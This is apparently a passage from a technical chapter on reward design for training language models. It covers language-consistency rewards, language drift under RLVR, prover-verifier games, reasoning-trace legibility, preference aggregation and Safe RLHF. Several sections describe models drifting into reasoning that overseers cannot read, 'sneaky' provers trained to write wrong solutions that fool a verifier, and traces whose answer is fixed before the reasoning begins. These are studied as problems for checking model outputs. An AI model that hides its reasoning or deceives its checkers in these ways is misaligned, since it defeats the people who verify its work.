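If the target language is English and a 200-word trace contains 150 English words, the term is 0.75. To measure the term's effect, DeepSeek-AI trained a smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, with and without it. Language consistency got steadily worse during training without the term but held steady with it. Adding the term left mathematics scores comparable and lowered coding scores slightly. DeepSeek-AI accepted the lower coding scores because people prefer traces they can read.

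The reward measures the share of words in the prompt's language, and by that measure R1 was more consistent than R1-Zero, even though the table above shows that it switched languages on more problems. Li and colleagues suspect that always taking the most probable token affected the result in the table. R1-Zero switched rarely but stayed in the other language for longer. A reward that counted switches would better serve readers who find them distracting.

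Mixing languages can help accuracy. When Li and colleagues blocked QwQ-32B-Preview from writing anything but Chinese, its accuracy on the Chinese MATH problems fell by 5.6 percentage points. The same restriction raised its accuracy on questions from the Chinese college entrance examination. Neither result shows how much accuracy a model must lose to produce a readable trace, because blocking words in a finished model disrupts patterns it learned in training. DeepSeek-AI's comparison is better evidence, since its model could adapt to the language reward during training, and its accuracy fell only slightly.

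The language reward also covers only a small part of readability. A trace of English words in a meaningless order would score a perfect 1. R1's clarity came partly from the thousands of examples of conversational, human-like reasoning that DeepSeek-AI trained it on before reinforcement learning.

### How far can the language drift?

Reasoning traces can become hard to read even when they stay in English. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) describes a small model that, after RLVR on school mathematics, confused the price of a dog with the price of grooming it. The paper also quotes fragments of the private reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5, one of which reads, in full, "Ear illusions." Final answers can become hard to read too. Users have built tools to translate the house style of Anthropic's Claude models into ordinary English, and one of these turns "Merge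 is owner-gated; only owners can land" into "Only owners can merge." The paper does not test whether correctness rewards produced that style.

The paper's main argument starts from how a policy arrives at an answer. Write z for a reasoning trace and a for a final answer. The probability that the policy gives answer a to prompt x is

$$\pi(a\mid x)=\sum_{z}\pi(z\mid x)\,\pi(a\mid x,z),$$

where the sum runs over every possible trace. A correctness reward depends only on the left-hand side. Suppose the policy stops writing a readable trace and starts writing gibberish that leads to the right answer equally often. The left-hand side, and so the average reward, stays the same.

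Sullivan and Koller define language drift as the KL divergence between human writing and the policy's, and prove that training on correctness alone puts no upper limit on it. Supervised training on a fixed set of examples does limit drift, because a model that drifted too far would fit the examples worse.

The proof leaves out the KL penalty, which would penalize gibberish if the starting model seldom wrote any. R1-Zero's small penalty and changing reference model would have let drift accumulate. The proof also shows only that drift is possible, but in Sullivan and Koller's experiments models did drift, and they drifted further under RLVR than under supervised training when the starting model could not already do the task. Separate runs from the same model on the same data developed different language habits. If that holds for larger models, a model may struggle to read another's trace even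 when both were trained on the same tasks.

A further, more pessimistic theorem in the paper states that any limit on drift also limits the reward a policy can reach. The theorem holds even if the reasoning never changes, so it doesn't show that clear reasoning must reduce accuracy. Suppose that people give the right answer to a question 90% of the time and one particular wrong answer 10% of the time, and that a policy reproduces their reasoning word for word, so its traces are exactly as readable as theirs. If the policy then gives the right answer 99.9% of the time, its drift is 0.37. If it errs once in a million attempts, its drift is 1.06, and the drift grows without limit as the error rate approaches zero.

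Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that changes in the answers alone can account for the drift. They still count this as drift in language because the same words now lead to a different conclusion. They also do not establish how much a given limit would reduce reward in practice. The theorem is therefore weak evidence for a trade-off between accuracy and clarity, and experiments are needed to measure the size of any trade-off.

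### Prover-verifier games

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) measured the trade-off with human readers in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They first trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics, rewarding it only for correct answers. Its solutions grew longer because it began to solve each problem in several ways, and they later became largely unintelligible, though the answers were still correct.

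The team then gave contractors 45 seconds per solution to decide whether it was correct. They were accurate on solutions from the starting model, but slower and less accurate on those from the trained one. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that errors nearly doubled. Accuracy fell most on problems that the model often got wrong, where a human check would be most useful. Training included a small KL penalty, which evidently did not keep the solutions readable.

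To fix this, the team set up a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier, which learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. The team instructs the prover to be either "helpful", writing correct solutions that the verifier scores highly, or "sneaky", writing *incorrect* solutions that the verifier scores highly. After each round, the team trains a new verifier on a mixture that includes the latest sneaky solutions, so the next sneaky prover has to find new ways to fool it. A helpful solution scores well only if the verifier can distinguish it from a convincing incorrect one.

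The reward that worked best starts from the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score of all attempts in the batch, including that solution. An invented batch of four solutions from a helpful prover illustrates this.

| Solution | Verifier's score, relative to average | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and convincing | +3 | +3 |
| Wrong but convincing | +2 | −2 |
| Correct but unconvincing | −1 | −1 |
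| Wrong and unconvincing | −4 | −1 |

The signs of the first two rewards swap for a sneaky prover. A correct solution that the small verifier fails to recognise gets no more reward than an unconvincing wrong one, which probably helps explain why the method loses some accuracy. The team also tried a reward that put correctness first, but the verifier did not become steadily harder to fool under it.

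After several rounds, contractors could judge the helpful prover's solutions about as well as the starting model's. However, according to OpenAI, the method improved accuracy only half as much as correctness-only training did. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, report final accuracies of 60% for this method and 80% for correctness-only training. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax.

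They also tested a version closer to ordinary RLHF, in which the prover was assigned no role and its reward was the verifier's score. The verifier again became harder to fool over the rounds, but the contractors' accuracy did not change significantly. The human part of that test was a pilot with design flaws, so it is only weak evidence that an adversary is necessary for a learned score to improve legibility.

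The size of the verifier also mattered. Verifiers with between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's computing budget gave similar results. A verifier with a ten-thousandth of the budget produced weak provers that were hard to follow, while one as large as the prover produced accurate provers that were also hard to follow. All of these results come from a single set of easy problems with known answers.

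Kirchner and colleagues suspected that their design overstated the tax, because the model had to use the same text to work out the answer and to explain it to the reader. They suggested letting one model solve the problem without having to be clear and training another to write up the result. Kim and Lee built such a system. They train the solver on correctness alone, and a "translator" then rewrites each solution so that a small verifier can check it, while keeping the solver's answer.

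| Model, tested on school mathematics | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator removed nearly all of the accuracy loss, but the comparison may overstate its benefit. Kim and Lee note that the prover in their version of the ordinary game had no room to reason before writing its proof, which could also have lowered its accuracy. They did not test the translations with human readers, and report only that the translations became shorter and more structured. A translation also does not have to describe how the solver reached its answer, so it is more useful to a user who wants to check a result than to a developer who wants to know what the model was doing.

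### Can a weaker model use the trace?

In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) tested newer models on a much larger scale, using 84,396 traces from 12 open models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and law-school logic puzzles. They gave a small model progressively longer opening portions of each trace that reached the right answer, starting with the first few per cent, and had it finish from there. The small model's average accuracy over all the portions measures how useful the trace was to it. A trace that jumps from the question to the answer scores badly because it offers no help until the end.

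Accuracy and usefulness had a correlation of −0.39, so the more accurate models tended to write traces that were less useful to weak models. Adjusting for length hardly changed the correlation (−0.37). The table shows six of the twelve models.

| Model | Accuracy | Rank for usefulness | Rank for brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 11 | 4 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 1 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 3 | 11 |
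| Magistral-Small | 62% | 12 | 2 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 2 | 12 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49% | 7 | 1 |

The pattern for accuracy has large exceptions. Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 were among the four most accurate models and the three most useful. Across all twelve models, the rank correlation between accuracy and usefulness is only about −0.17, which could easily be chance with so few models.

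Usefulness is more strongly linked to length, with a correlation of 0.68. OpenReasoning-32B wrote 5,716 tokens on average and came second for usefulness, while Gemma-3-12B wrote 686 and came seventh. A concise trace may omit steps that a strong model can fill in but a weak one can't. Clarity for a weaker reader can therefore conflict with brevity, and a length penalty may make a trace harder to check even if accuracy doesn't fall.

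The team also asked small models to judge whether traces were correct, because a model that can continue a trace may not be able to find a mistake in it. On mathematics, the two abilities went together. When the team planted errors, the small judges' error reports were right more often for models that wrote more useful traces (a correlation of 0.90). On the science questions, no such relation remained after adjusting for length, probably because the small judges lacked the knowledge to judge even clearly written traces.

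Roytburg and colleagues then scored the traces with two open reward models trained on preferences. On problems that all twelve models had solved, the scores were barely correlated with usefulness (−0.09 and −0.08 across models and datasets). A third reward model, built to grade individual steps in mathematical reasoning, did no better. So adding an off-the-shelf reward model to a correctness check is unlikely to make reasoning easier for a weaker reader to use.

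These results don't show that the reward caused the differences. The twelve models come from several developers and differ in size, pretraining data and training methods, and at least one, DeepSeek-R1-Distill, learned to reason by imitating another model's traces. Roytburg and colleagues say that their results are correlations, and they used no human readers.

### The same model before and after training

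Measuring one model's traces before and after RLVR better isolates the effect of the reward. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) did this in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* with Qwen2.5-3B on 40 kinds of puzzle, training it with a reward for the final answer.

They measure clarity by what they call sufficiency. They delete the answer from a trace and ask another model, GPT-4o-mini, to work it out once from the trace and the question, and once from the trace alone. The trace scores 1 if the two attempts agree and 0 otherwise. A trace that reads "apply each operation in turn, then read off the result" would fail, since nobody could recover the answer from it without the question.

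They also measured whether the model needed its own reasoning. They cut the trace off after each token, made the model answer immediately, and computed

$$\text{causal importance}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\mathrm{JS}(p_k,\,p_T).$$

Here T is the number of tokens in the trace, p_k is the probability of the model's eventual answer after the first k tokens, and p_T is its probability after the whole trace. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is related to the KL divergence and is zero when the two probabilities are equal. A score near zero means that the model's answer was effectively fixed before it began to reason.

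RLVR lowered sufficiency on 17 of the 40 tasks and causal importance on 19. On one puzzle about transforming a grid of numbers, accuracy rose while the traces shrank to vague plans that no longer showed the intermediate grids.

A likely explanation is that the model could solve many of these puzzles without writing out its reasoning. The team trained it again without allowing it to reason. On tasks where the original traces had ended up with low scores on both measures, the model that answered directly was about 5 percentage points more accurate on average. On the other tasks, reasoning improved accuracy by about 18 points. A correctness reward gives the model no incentive to keep its trace informative when the trace doesn't improve accuracy.

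By contrast, on tasks where RLVR raised accuracy by more than 50 points, both measures reliably improved. This suggests that correctness training can make reasoning clearer when the problem requires the model to write out real intermediate steps. Kirchner and colleagues used a model that was already good at its problems, which may be why their result looks worse than some of these.

Yu and colleagues found two ways to prevent vague traces. One was to show the model worked examples before RLVR. On eight tasks where both scores had been close to zero, sufficiency ended below 0.1 with no examples, at about 0.65 with 64, and at about 0.75 with 512. Accuracy also rose, from roughly 30% to between 50% and 63% with the larger sets.

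The other approach was to add the sufficiency score to the correctness reward. Traces became clearer and accuracy stayed about the same as under plain RLVR, so there was no legibility tax in this case. A policy could exploit such a reward by copying the question into its trace. The team still found an improvement after removing restatements of the question before scoring, which addresses most of that concern.

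GPT-4o-mini is stronger than the model whose traces it read. Its low scores are therefore stronger evidence that those traces were unclear, since a weaker reader would presumably do no better with them. The high scores show only that a capable reader could recover the answer. They leave open whether a small model or a hurried person could catch a mistake.

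## Why does a single reward fix the trade-off in advance?

Yu and colleagues added a clarity score to the correctness reward to make reasoning traces clearer. Adding the two meant deciding how much correctness a given amount of clarity was worth. Any reward that depends on several qualities sets a trade-off between them, and training builds that trade-off into the policy whether or not anyone chose it.

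### Exchange rates nobody chose

The training algorithm receives only the total, so it treats two responses with the same total as equally good, however they earned it. Suppose a reward is 2 points higher for a correct answer and half a point higher for every extra 100 words. A wrong answer that is 400 words longer than a correct one then ties with it, and one that is 500 words longer wins. If the reward r changes smoothly with two qualities q₁ and q₂, the exchange rate is

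$$\frac{\partial r/\partial q_1}{\partial r/\partial q_2},$$

which is the amount of q₂ that makes up for losing one unit of q₁. In a learned reward model, the rate can differ from prompt to prompt.

The Arena votes that Fradkin and colleagues analysed allow a rough estimate of a real trade-off. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the 60% win rate for one extra standard deviation of length corresponds to a score gap of about 0.41, and the 57% win rate for a response with perfect accuracy over one rated 7 out of 10 corresponds to about 0.28. If the two effects add up, one extra standard deviation of length would offset a loss of about 4.3 points of accuracy out of 10 in a reward model fitted to these votes, although nobody asked the voters whether they would accept that trade-off.

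Some developers explicitly set the rate at which one objective trades against another. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) trains search agents on an answer score plus 0.25 times a score for finding useful material along the way. Both scores run from 0 to 1, so a perfect answer always outranks a worthless one, regardless of the search. But among partly correct answers, a better search can lift a less correct answer above a more correct one. An answer that scores 0.6 after a perfect search gets 0.85, while one that scores 0.8 after a useless search gets 0.80. To choose the coefficient, the team applied several candidates to 3,840 saved attempts and counted how often each reversed the order of two attempts at the same question.

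A reward that only checks correctness gives no direct weight to other qualities, such as clarity. If one policy is right 80.0% of the time and writes clearly, and another is right 80.1% of the time and writes gibberish, the second has the higher average reward, and no gain in clarity could make up the difference. Training can still change other qualities indirectly, for example by making reasoning longer when that solves more problems, and the KL penalty gives some weight to whatever the starting model did. But neither effect reflects a decision about how much clarity matters.

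### When raters disagree

A learned reward model also has to settle disagreements between people. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a comparison but is not part of the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity or income, or the quality the rater was told to judge. They prove that Bradley–Terry training resolves such disagreements by a voting rule, the Borda count.

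Take three responses to a risky question. A is complete but dangerous, B is careful, and C is a refusal. Suppose 60% of raters rank them A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Write p(a, b) for the share of raters who prefer response a to response b, with a tie counting as half. The Borda count is the average of these shares over all the responses:

$$\mathrm{BC}(a)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b\in\mathcal{A}}p(a,b).$$

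Here 𝒜 is the set of responses and |𝒜| is their number. Each response ties with itself, which adds 0.5 to its sum.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (complete, dangerous) | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.57 |
| B (careful) | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.63 |
| C (refusal) | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.30 |

B has the highest count, so the reward model scores it highest, although 60% of raters put A first and A beats each of the others by 60 to 40. The Bradley–Terry scores are 0 for A, about 0.31 for B and about −1.24 for C, so the fitted model predicts that people prefer B to A 58% of the time, when only 40% do. Policy training then enlarges the gap, and with β at 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of B over A by about 21.

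The proof is short. At the lowest point of the Bradley–Terry loss, the derivative with respect to each score is zero, which means that for every response a

$$\sum_{c\in\mathcal{A}}\sigma\big(\hat r(a)-\hat r(c)\big)=\sum_{c\in\mathcal{A}}p(a,c).$$

The left side adds up the win rates that the model predicts for a, and the right side adds up the ones in the data, which is the Borda count times the number of responses. The left side rises with the score r̂(a), so a response with a higher Borda count must have a higher score. (Siththaranjan and colleagues also allow a small penalty on large scores, which leaves the argument intact.)

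The theorem assumes unlimited data, a model flexible enough to give any scores, and comparisons spread evenly over all pairs. Real training sets don't meet these conditions exactly, and the last one matters a good deal. If the raters had compared only A with B, A would have won. Including a refusal that no rater ranks first therefore changes which of the other two responses the policy learns to write. The reward model's exchange rate depends on who the raters are and which responses they happened to compare.

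B may well be the better choice here, since nobody ranks it last, while 40% of raters rank A last. But the developers never chose this voting rule, and it gives worse results in other cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a response's Borda count equals its average percentile on each rater's own scale. An intense preference therefore counts for little more than a mild one.

They illustrate this with a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, matters greatly to a minority of users and slightly annoys the rest. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 point from reading about it and 20% gain 10. The average benefit is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points, so the chatbot should mention the grant. But 80% of the comparisons favour answers that leave it out, so the reward model learns to give lower scores to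 answers that mention it.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that different sets of benefits can produce identical comparisons, so no algorithm can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone. When the disagreement is random noise with the same distribution for every response, however, the learned ranking matches the ranking by average benefit.

The Borda count also gives raters a reason to lie. If the 60% who favour A falsely report the order A, C, B, then B's count falls from 0.63 to 0.43, C's rises to 0.50, and A wins with 0.57.

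### Predicting a range of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy is to have the reward model predict a distribution of scores for each response instead of one number. In one version, it predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and the probability that people prefer a to b is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{s_a^2+s_b^2}}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. In another version, the model gives a probability to each of several evenly spaced scores. Either way, a wide distribution is a warning that raters judged the response by different standards. More data does not remove the spread, because it represents disagreement and not a shortage of examples.

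Developers can then reward a response according to a low percentile of its score distribution. Suppose a harmful but detailed response has a mean score of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.5, while a safe one has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.3. At the 1st percentile, the harmful response scores about −1.5 and the safe one about 0.3, so the safe one gets the higher reward.

To test this, the team used a public Anthropic dataset in which raters judged half the comparisons for helpfulness and honesty and the other half for harmlessness. They then took jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer, and counted how often each reward model scored the harmful response above the safe one.

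| Reward model | Labels used | Harmful response scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distribution, mean score | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distribution, lowest 1% | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The mean of the predicted distribution did worse than an ordinary reward model, so the improvement came from reading the distribution cautiously. How cautious to be is also a trade-off that somebody has to choose, and training a policy on the lowest 1% would fix that choice in advance. The team tested only reward models here, so the table doesn't show how a trained policy would behave.

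Another approach is to let raters report the conflict. Bradley–Terry training assumes that people can rank any two options, and developers often discard pairs that raters can't rank. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) add "equally good" and "incomparable" to the possible labels and learn several scores per option. In their model, the "incomparable" label becomes more likely as the score differences between two options vary more across objectives. For example, with two objectives and illustrative parameters (α = 1, β = 0 and γ = 1 in the paper's notation), the model gives an 84% chance that a rater will clearly prefer an option that is 3 points better on both. If the option is 3 points better on one and 3 points worse on the other, the model gives a 94% chance that the rater will label the pair "incomparable".

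This keeps the trade-off out of the labels, but the developers have to know how many objectives there are. Drago and colleagues also prove that, with two or more objectives, no model with the behaviour they require can have a convex loss, so fitting such a model may stop at a solution that is not the best.

### Weighted sums and the responses they miss

If developers know which quality each comparison or check concerns, they can keep a separate score for each and combine the scores themselves. Felten, Talbi and Danoy (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition*, call any function that turns several scores into one a scalarisation. The most common is the weighted sum, or linear scalarisation:

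$$R_w(x,y)=\sum_{i=1}^{m}w_i\,r_i(x,y),\qquad w_i\ge 0,\quad \sum_{i=1}^{m}w_i=1.$$

Here m is the number of objectives, r_i is the score for objective i, and w_i is its weight. The weights make the exchange rate between objectives explicit. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, one point on the first objective is worth four on the second.

A standard criticism of weighted sums is that they can't reach some points on the Pareto front. For example, responses A, B and C to one prompt might score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on helpfulness and harmlessness. None dominates another, so all three are on the front. If helpfulness has weight w and harmlessness has weight 1 − w, the totals are 10w for A, 10(1 − w) for B and 4 for C. Either A or B always totals at least 5, so no weights select C. (If C scored (6, 6), any w between 0.4 and 0.6 would select it.) On a graph of the two scores, C lies in a dent in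 the front, below the straight line from A to B.

In *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, Shah and Jeewa (2025) found the same problem in a simple game. A submarine collects treasure, and the more valuable treasure takes longer to reach. The Pareto front has ten solutions and is concave throughout. Training with 11 weightings found only the two extreme solutions. Pareto Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a set of undominated options instead of a single score, found nine of the ten.

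### Averages and single responses

A language model samples its responses, so it can mix them. A policy that picks A or B with equal probability averages 5 on each objective, while one that always writes C averages only 4 on each. C is therefore not on the Pareto front of average scores, and nothing is lost when the weighted sum never selects it.

The same holds for any set of responses. For a given prompt, let J(π) be the list of average scores for policy π. If a new policy follows π₁ with probability t and π₂ otherwise, its averages are

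$$J\big(t\,\pi_1+(1-t)\,\pi_2\big)=t\,J(\pi_1)+(1-t)\,J(\pi_2).$$

Every point on the straight line between two achievable averages is therefore achievable too, so the set of averages is convex. Each point on the Pareto front of a convex set has the highest weighted total for some choice of weights. Shu, Shang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Pareto Set for Multi-Objective Continuous Robot Control*, conclude that weighted sums can find the whole front. They rely on a 2023 proof by Lu and colleagues of the corresponding result for tasks with many steps.

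Even then, weights may not single out the point a developer wants. In the example, equal weights give A, B and every mixture of the two the same total of 5. A KL penalty breaks the tie, but the resulting mixture is very sensitive to the weights. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write any of the three responses and β is 0.1. With equal weights, the optimal policy writes A and B about half the time each. When w rises to 0.51, it writes A 88% of the time, and at 0.55 it writes B less than once in 20,000 responses.

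Averages also hide what each user gets. The coin-tossing policy averages (5, 5), but every response it writes scores zero on one objective. One user gets dangerous instructions and another gets a useless refusal, and the safe answer doesn't cancel the harm of the dangerous one. The average is still the right measure for some objectives, such as response length. A company that pays for computing cares about the total number of tokens, so long and short responses can balance out.

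Developers who care about each response can use a non-linear reward, such as the lower of the two scores. The table compares four policies. The last two columns differ only in whether one takes the lower score before or after averaging.

| Policy | Average scores | Average equal-weight total | Average of the lower score | Lower of the average scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | (10, 0) | 5 | 0 | 0 |
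| Always B | (0, 10) | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Always C | (4, 4) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Coin toss between A and B | (5, 5) | 5 | 0 | 5 |

If the reward for each response is the lower of its two scores, C wins. This reward is still a single number per response, so a single number can favour balance. The weighted sum's linearity prevents it from doing so.

Using the lower score as the reward also has drawbacks. It gives (4, 4) and (10, 4) the same reward, and it depends on how the developers scale the two scores. In a GRPO group that contains only copies of A and B, every reward is zero and the policy learns nothing. The rule also fixes a trade-off, because it ranks (4, 4) above (10, 3.9).

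Non-linear rewards have a further problem when a task gives rewards at many steps. As Shu and colleagues explain, standard algorithms assume that the value of a sequence is the sum of the values of its parts. This fails if the reward is the lower of two scores. When one step scores (10, 0) and the next scores (0, 10), each step's reward is 0, so the rewards sum to 0, but the lower of the two total scores is 10. This matters less in RLHF, where a response usually gets one reward at the end.

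In Shah and Jeewa's submarine game, a non-linear rule that minimises the largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point found three of the ten solutions, only one more than the weighted sum. In a second game with three objectives, the weighted sum found more solutions than the non-linear rule. Even when a rule can represent a balanced solution, training evidently may not find it.

### Is one number enough?

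These examples bear on a wider dispute about reinforcement learning. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving to maximise reward, meaning a single number. They accepted that an agent may have several objectives, but argued that one number can represent weighted combinations of them, as well as attitudes to risk. Their co-author Richard Sutton had reportedly gone further in 2015. According to *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, a forum post by critics of the idea, he responded to their talk by saying that there is "no such thing as a multiobjective problem".

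In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022) reply that weighted sums miss solutions in the concave parts of the Pareto front. They add that some preferences can't be written as a single number. One example is a strict priority, under which even the smallest gain in safety outweighs any gain in helpfulness.

Neither point is decisive for language models. The lower-score reward is a single number, and it can select a response in a dent. A strict priority is impossible to express as a single number only when the scores are continuous. If safety is pass or fail and helpfulness runs from 0 to 1, a reward of 2 for passing plus the helpfulness score ranks every safe response above every unsafe one.

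Vamplew and colleagues' objection about flexibility is harder to answer. If two objectives each have a weight of 0.5, a reward of 5 could come from scores of (10, 0), (0, 10) or (5, 5), and an agent that receives only the combined reward can't distinguish them. They give the example of a self-driving car trained on one reward that combines travel time, comfort, safety and fuel use. If fuel becomes expensive, the developers have to change the reward and train the car again. An agent that had learned about each component separately could switch immediately to a policy that uses less fuel.

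They also argue from biology. Animals have separate drives, such as hunger and thirst, and the value of food relative to water changes with the animal's state. Evolution complicates this argument because it selects only for reproductive success, yet it produced animals with many drives. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in a preprint of the same article, accept that an agent trained on a single reward might also develop several internal goals. They consider it more practical to design separate rewards directly than to hope the agent develops such goals itself.

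The preprint also argues that keeping objectives separate makes a system safer, because people can see which trade-off led to a bad decision and correct that trade-off without redesigning everything. This advantage is real but limited. Each separate reward can still be wrong, and a policy can exploit a flawed harmlessness score whether or not developers have combined it with other scores. The preprint concedes that human oversight might fail if a system became much more intelligent than its overseers.

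Much of the disagreement comes down to whether the preferences are known before training. For one developer with settled preferences, a well-chosen single reward can represent them. For millions of users who want different things, or one user who wants different things on different days, it fixes an answer too early. Felten and colleagues draw the same line between problems where the preferences are known in advance and problems where people choose from a set of solutions afterwards. (A single model can also take the weights as an input, which puts off the choice until someone uses it.)

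Even methods that keep the objectives separate must eventually combine them, because the optimiser can move the parameters in only one direction at a time. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues, 2026) found that the objectives pulled the parameters in opposing directions in 36% to 53% of training steps in simulated robot-control tasks. Adding up the advantages before clipping cancelled 60% to 65% of their size. The paper's method instead applies PPO's clipping to each objective separately before weighting the results. This method still uses a weighted sum, but it found a wider range of good trade-offs than earlier methods. Some failures that look like limits of weighted sums may therefore come from adding the objectives too early in the update.

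### Setting a limit instead of a weight

A constraint lets people specify how much harm they will tolerate, which they may find easier than saying how many points of helpfulness a point of harm is worth. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) trains a policy to be as helpful as possible while keeping harm below a limit.

Raters at a data company ranked pairs of responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and also marked each response as safe or unsafe against 14 categories of harm. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer ranks higher for helpfulness and a refusal ranks higher for harmlessness, so the rater doesn't have to weigh one against the other. Raters agreed with one another on 69.0% of helpfulness judgements and 66.5% of safety judgements, compared with 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference.

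The helpfulness rankings train an ordinary reward model R. The harmlessness labels train a cost model C, which gives higher scores to more harmful responses. Its loss for a pair is

$$-\log\sigma\big(C(y_w)-C(y_l)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_w C(y_w)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_l C(y_l)\big).$$

Here y_w is the more harmful response and y_l the less harmful one. The labels s_w and s_l are +1 for an unsafe response and −1 for a safe one. The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry loss. The other two terms push the scores of unsafe responses above zero and those of safe ones below it, which makes zero the boundary between safe and unsafe instead of an arbitrary point.

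Ideally, every response would have a cost of zero or less. Because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, Dai and colleagues limit the average instead:

$$\max_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}[R(x,y)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[C(x,y)]+d\le 0.$$

The constant d, which the developers choose, sets how strict the limit is. To enforce it, they introduce a multiplier λ, which can't be negative, and train the policy on

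$$\mathbb{E}[R(x,y)]-\lambda\,\big(\mathbb{E}[C(x,y)]+d\big).$$

Training alternates between updating the policy and updating λ. λ rises when the average cost is over the limit, which penalizes harm more heavily, and falls when the cost is under the limit, which gives helpfulness more weight. At any moment the policy is training on a weighted sum in which one point of cost cancels λ points of helpfulness. The developers choose the limit, and training searches for the value of λ that meets it.

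Limiting only the average cost brings back the earlier problem. If 80% of responses have a cost of −3 and 20% have a cost of +5, the average is −1.4, which satisfies a limit of zero even though one response in five is harmful. The same problem arises with responses A, B and C, which score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) for helpfulness and harmlessness. If every response must score at least 4 for harmlessness, C is the most helpful choice. If only the average must reach 4, writing A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time meets the limit and averages 6 for helpfulness, compared with 4 for C. A constraint can therefore select the balanced response that no weighted sum selects, but only if it applies to each response.

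Dai and colleagues applied the method to Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model, in three rounds. Before the second and third rounds, they searched for new prompts that made the model behave badly and added them to the training data. On the team's own test prompts, the share of responses that raters marked as harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. The model's Elo rating, computed from human judges' head-to-head comparisons, rose by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, this means the final model would beat the starting model about 89% of the time on helpfulness and 80% on harmlessness.

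Both qualities improved because the starting model was well inside the Pareto front, so these results don't show how steep the trade-off is for a good model. The added prompts probably also account for some of the safety gain.

The comparison with fixed weights better isolates the effect of the multiplier. The team trained policies on R − νC with seven values of ν, from 0.01 to 100. Low values made the policy helpful but less safe, and high values did the opposite. The policies with ν set to 1 and 2 were more balanced, but in GPT-4 evaluations they still improved less than the policy trained with an adjustable multiplier.

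In theory, a perfect optimiser given the final value of λ as a fixed weight from the start should do about as well. The advantage may come from changing the weight as the policy improves, or the best fixed weight may lie between the ones the developers tried. Either way, the adjustable multiplier saved them from searching for a good weight by hand.

Later methods address other weaknesses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that Safe RLHF does not formally guarantee that the trained model meets the limit, and proposes a version that meets it with high probability. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the adjustable multiplier with a fixed penalty.

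In Safe RLHF, developers set the limit d before training, just as they would set a weight. The limit applies to the cost model's scores, so developers can't use it to determine how many responses will be harmful. Changing the limit requires training the model again. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) avoids retraining by balancing reward against cost while the model generates its response, without changing the model's parameters.

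## What happens when several rewards are added together?

Safe RLHF needs a separate cost model and a multiplier that changes during training. Many developers do something simpler and add the rewards together. The result depends on the weights they choose, how the algorithm turns the total into an advantage, and how easy each goal is to reach.

### DeepSeek-R1's mixed reward

The last stage of R1's training had to make the model more helpful and less harmful while keeping its skill at mathematics and code. *DeepSeek-R1* gives the reward for a batch of data as

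$$r = r_{\text{reasoning}} + r_{\text{general}} + r_{\text{language}}.$$

The reasoning term is R1-Zero's automatic check and applies to mathematics, code and logic. The general term applies to everything else and consists of a reward model's score plus a format check. The language term rewards keeping the reasoning trace in one language, and DeepSeek-AI added it to the reward for both kinds of prompt.

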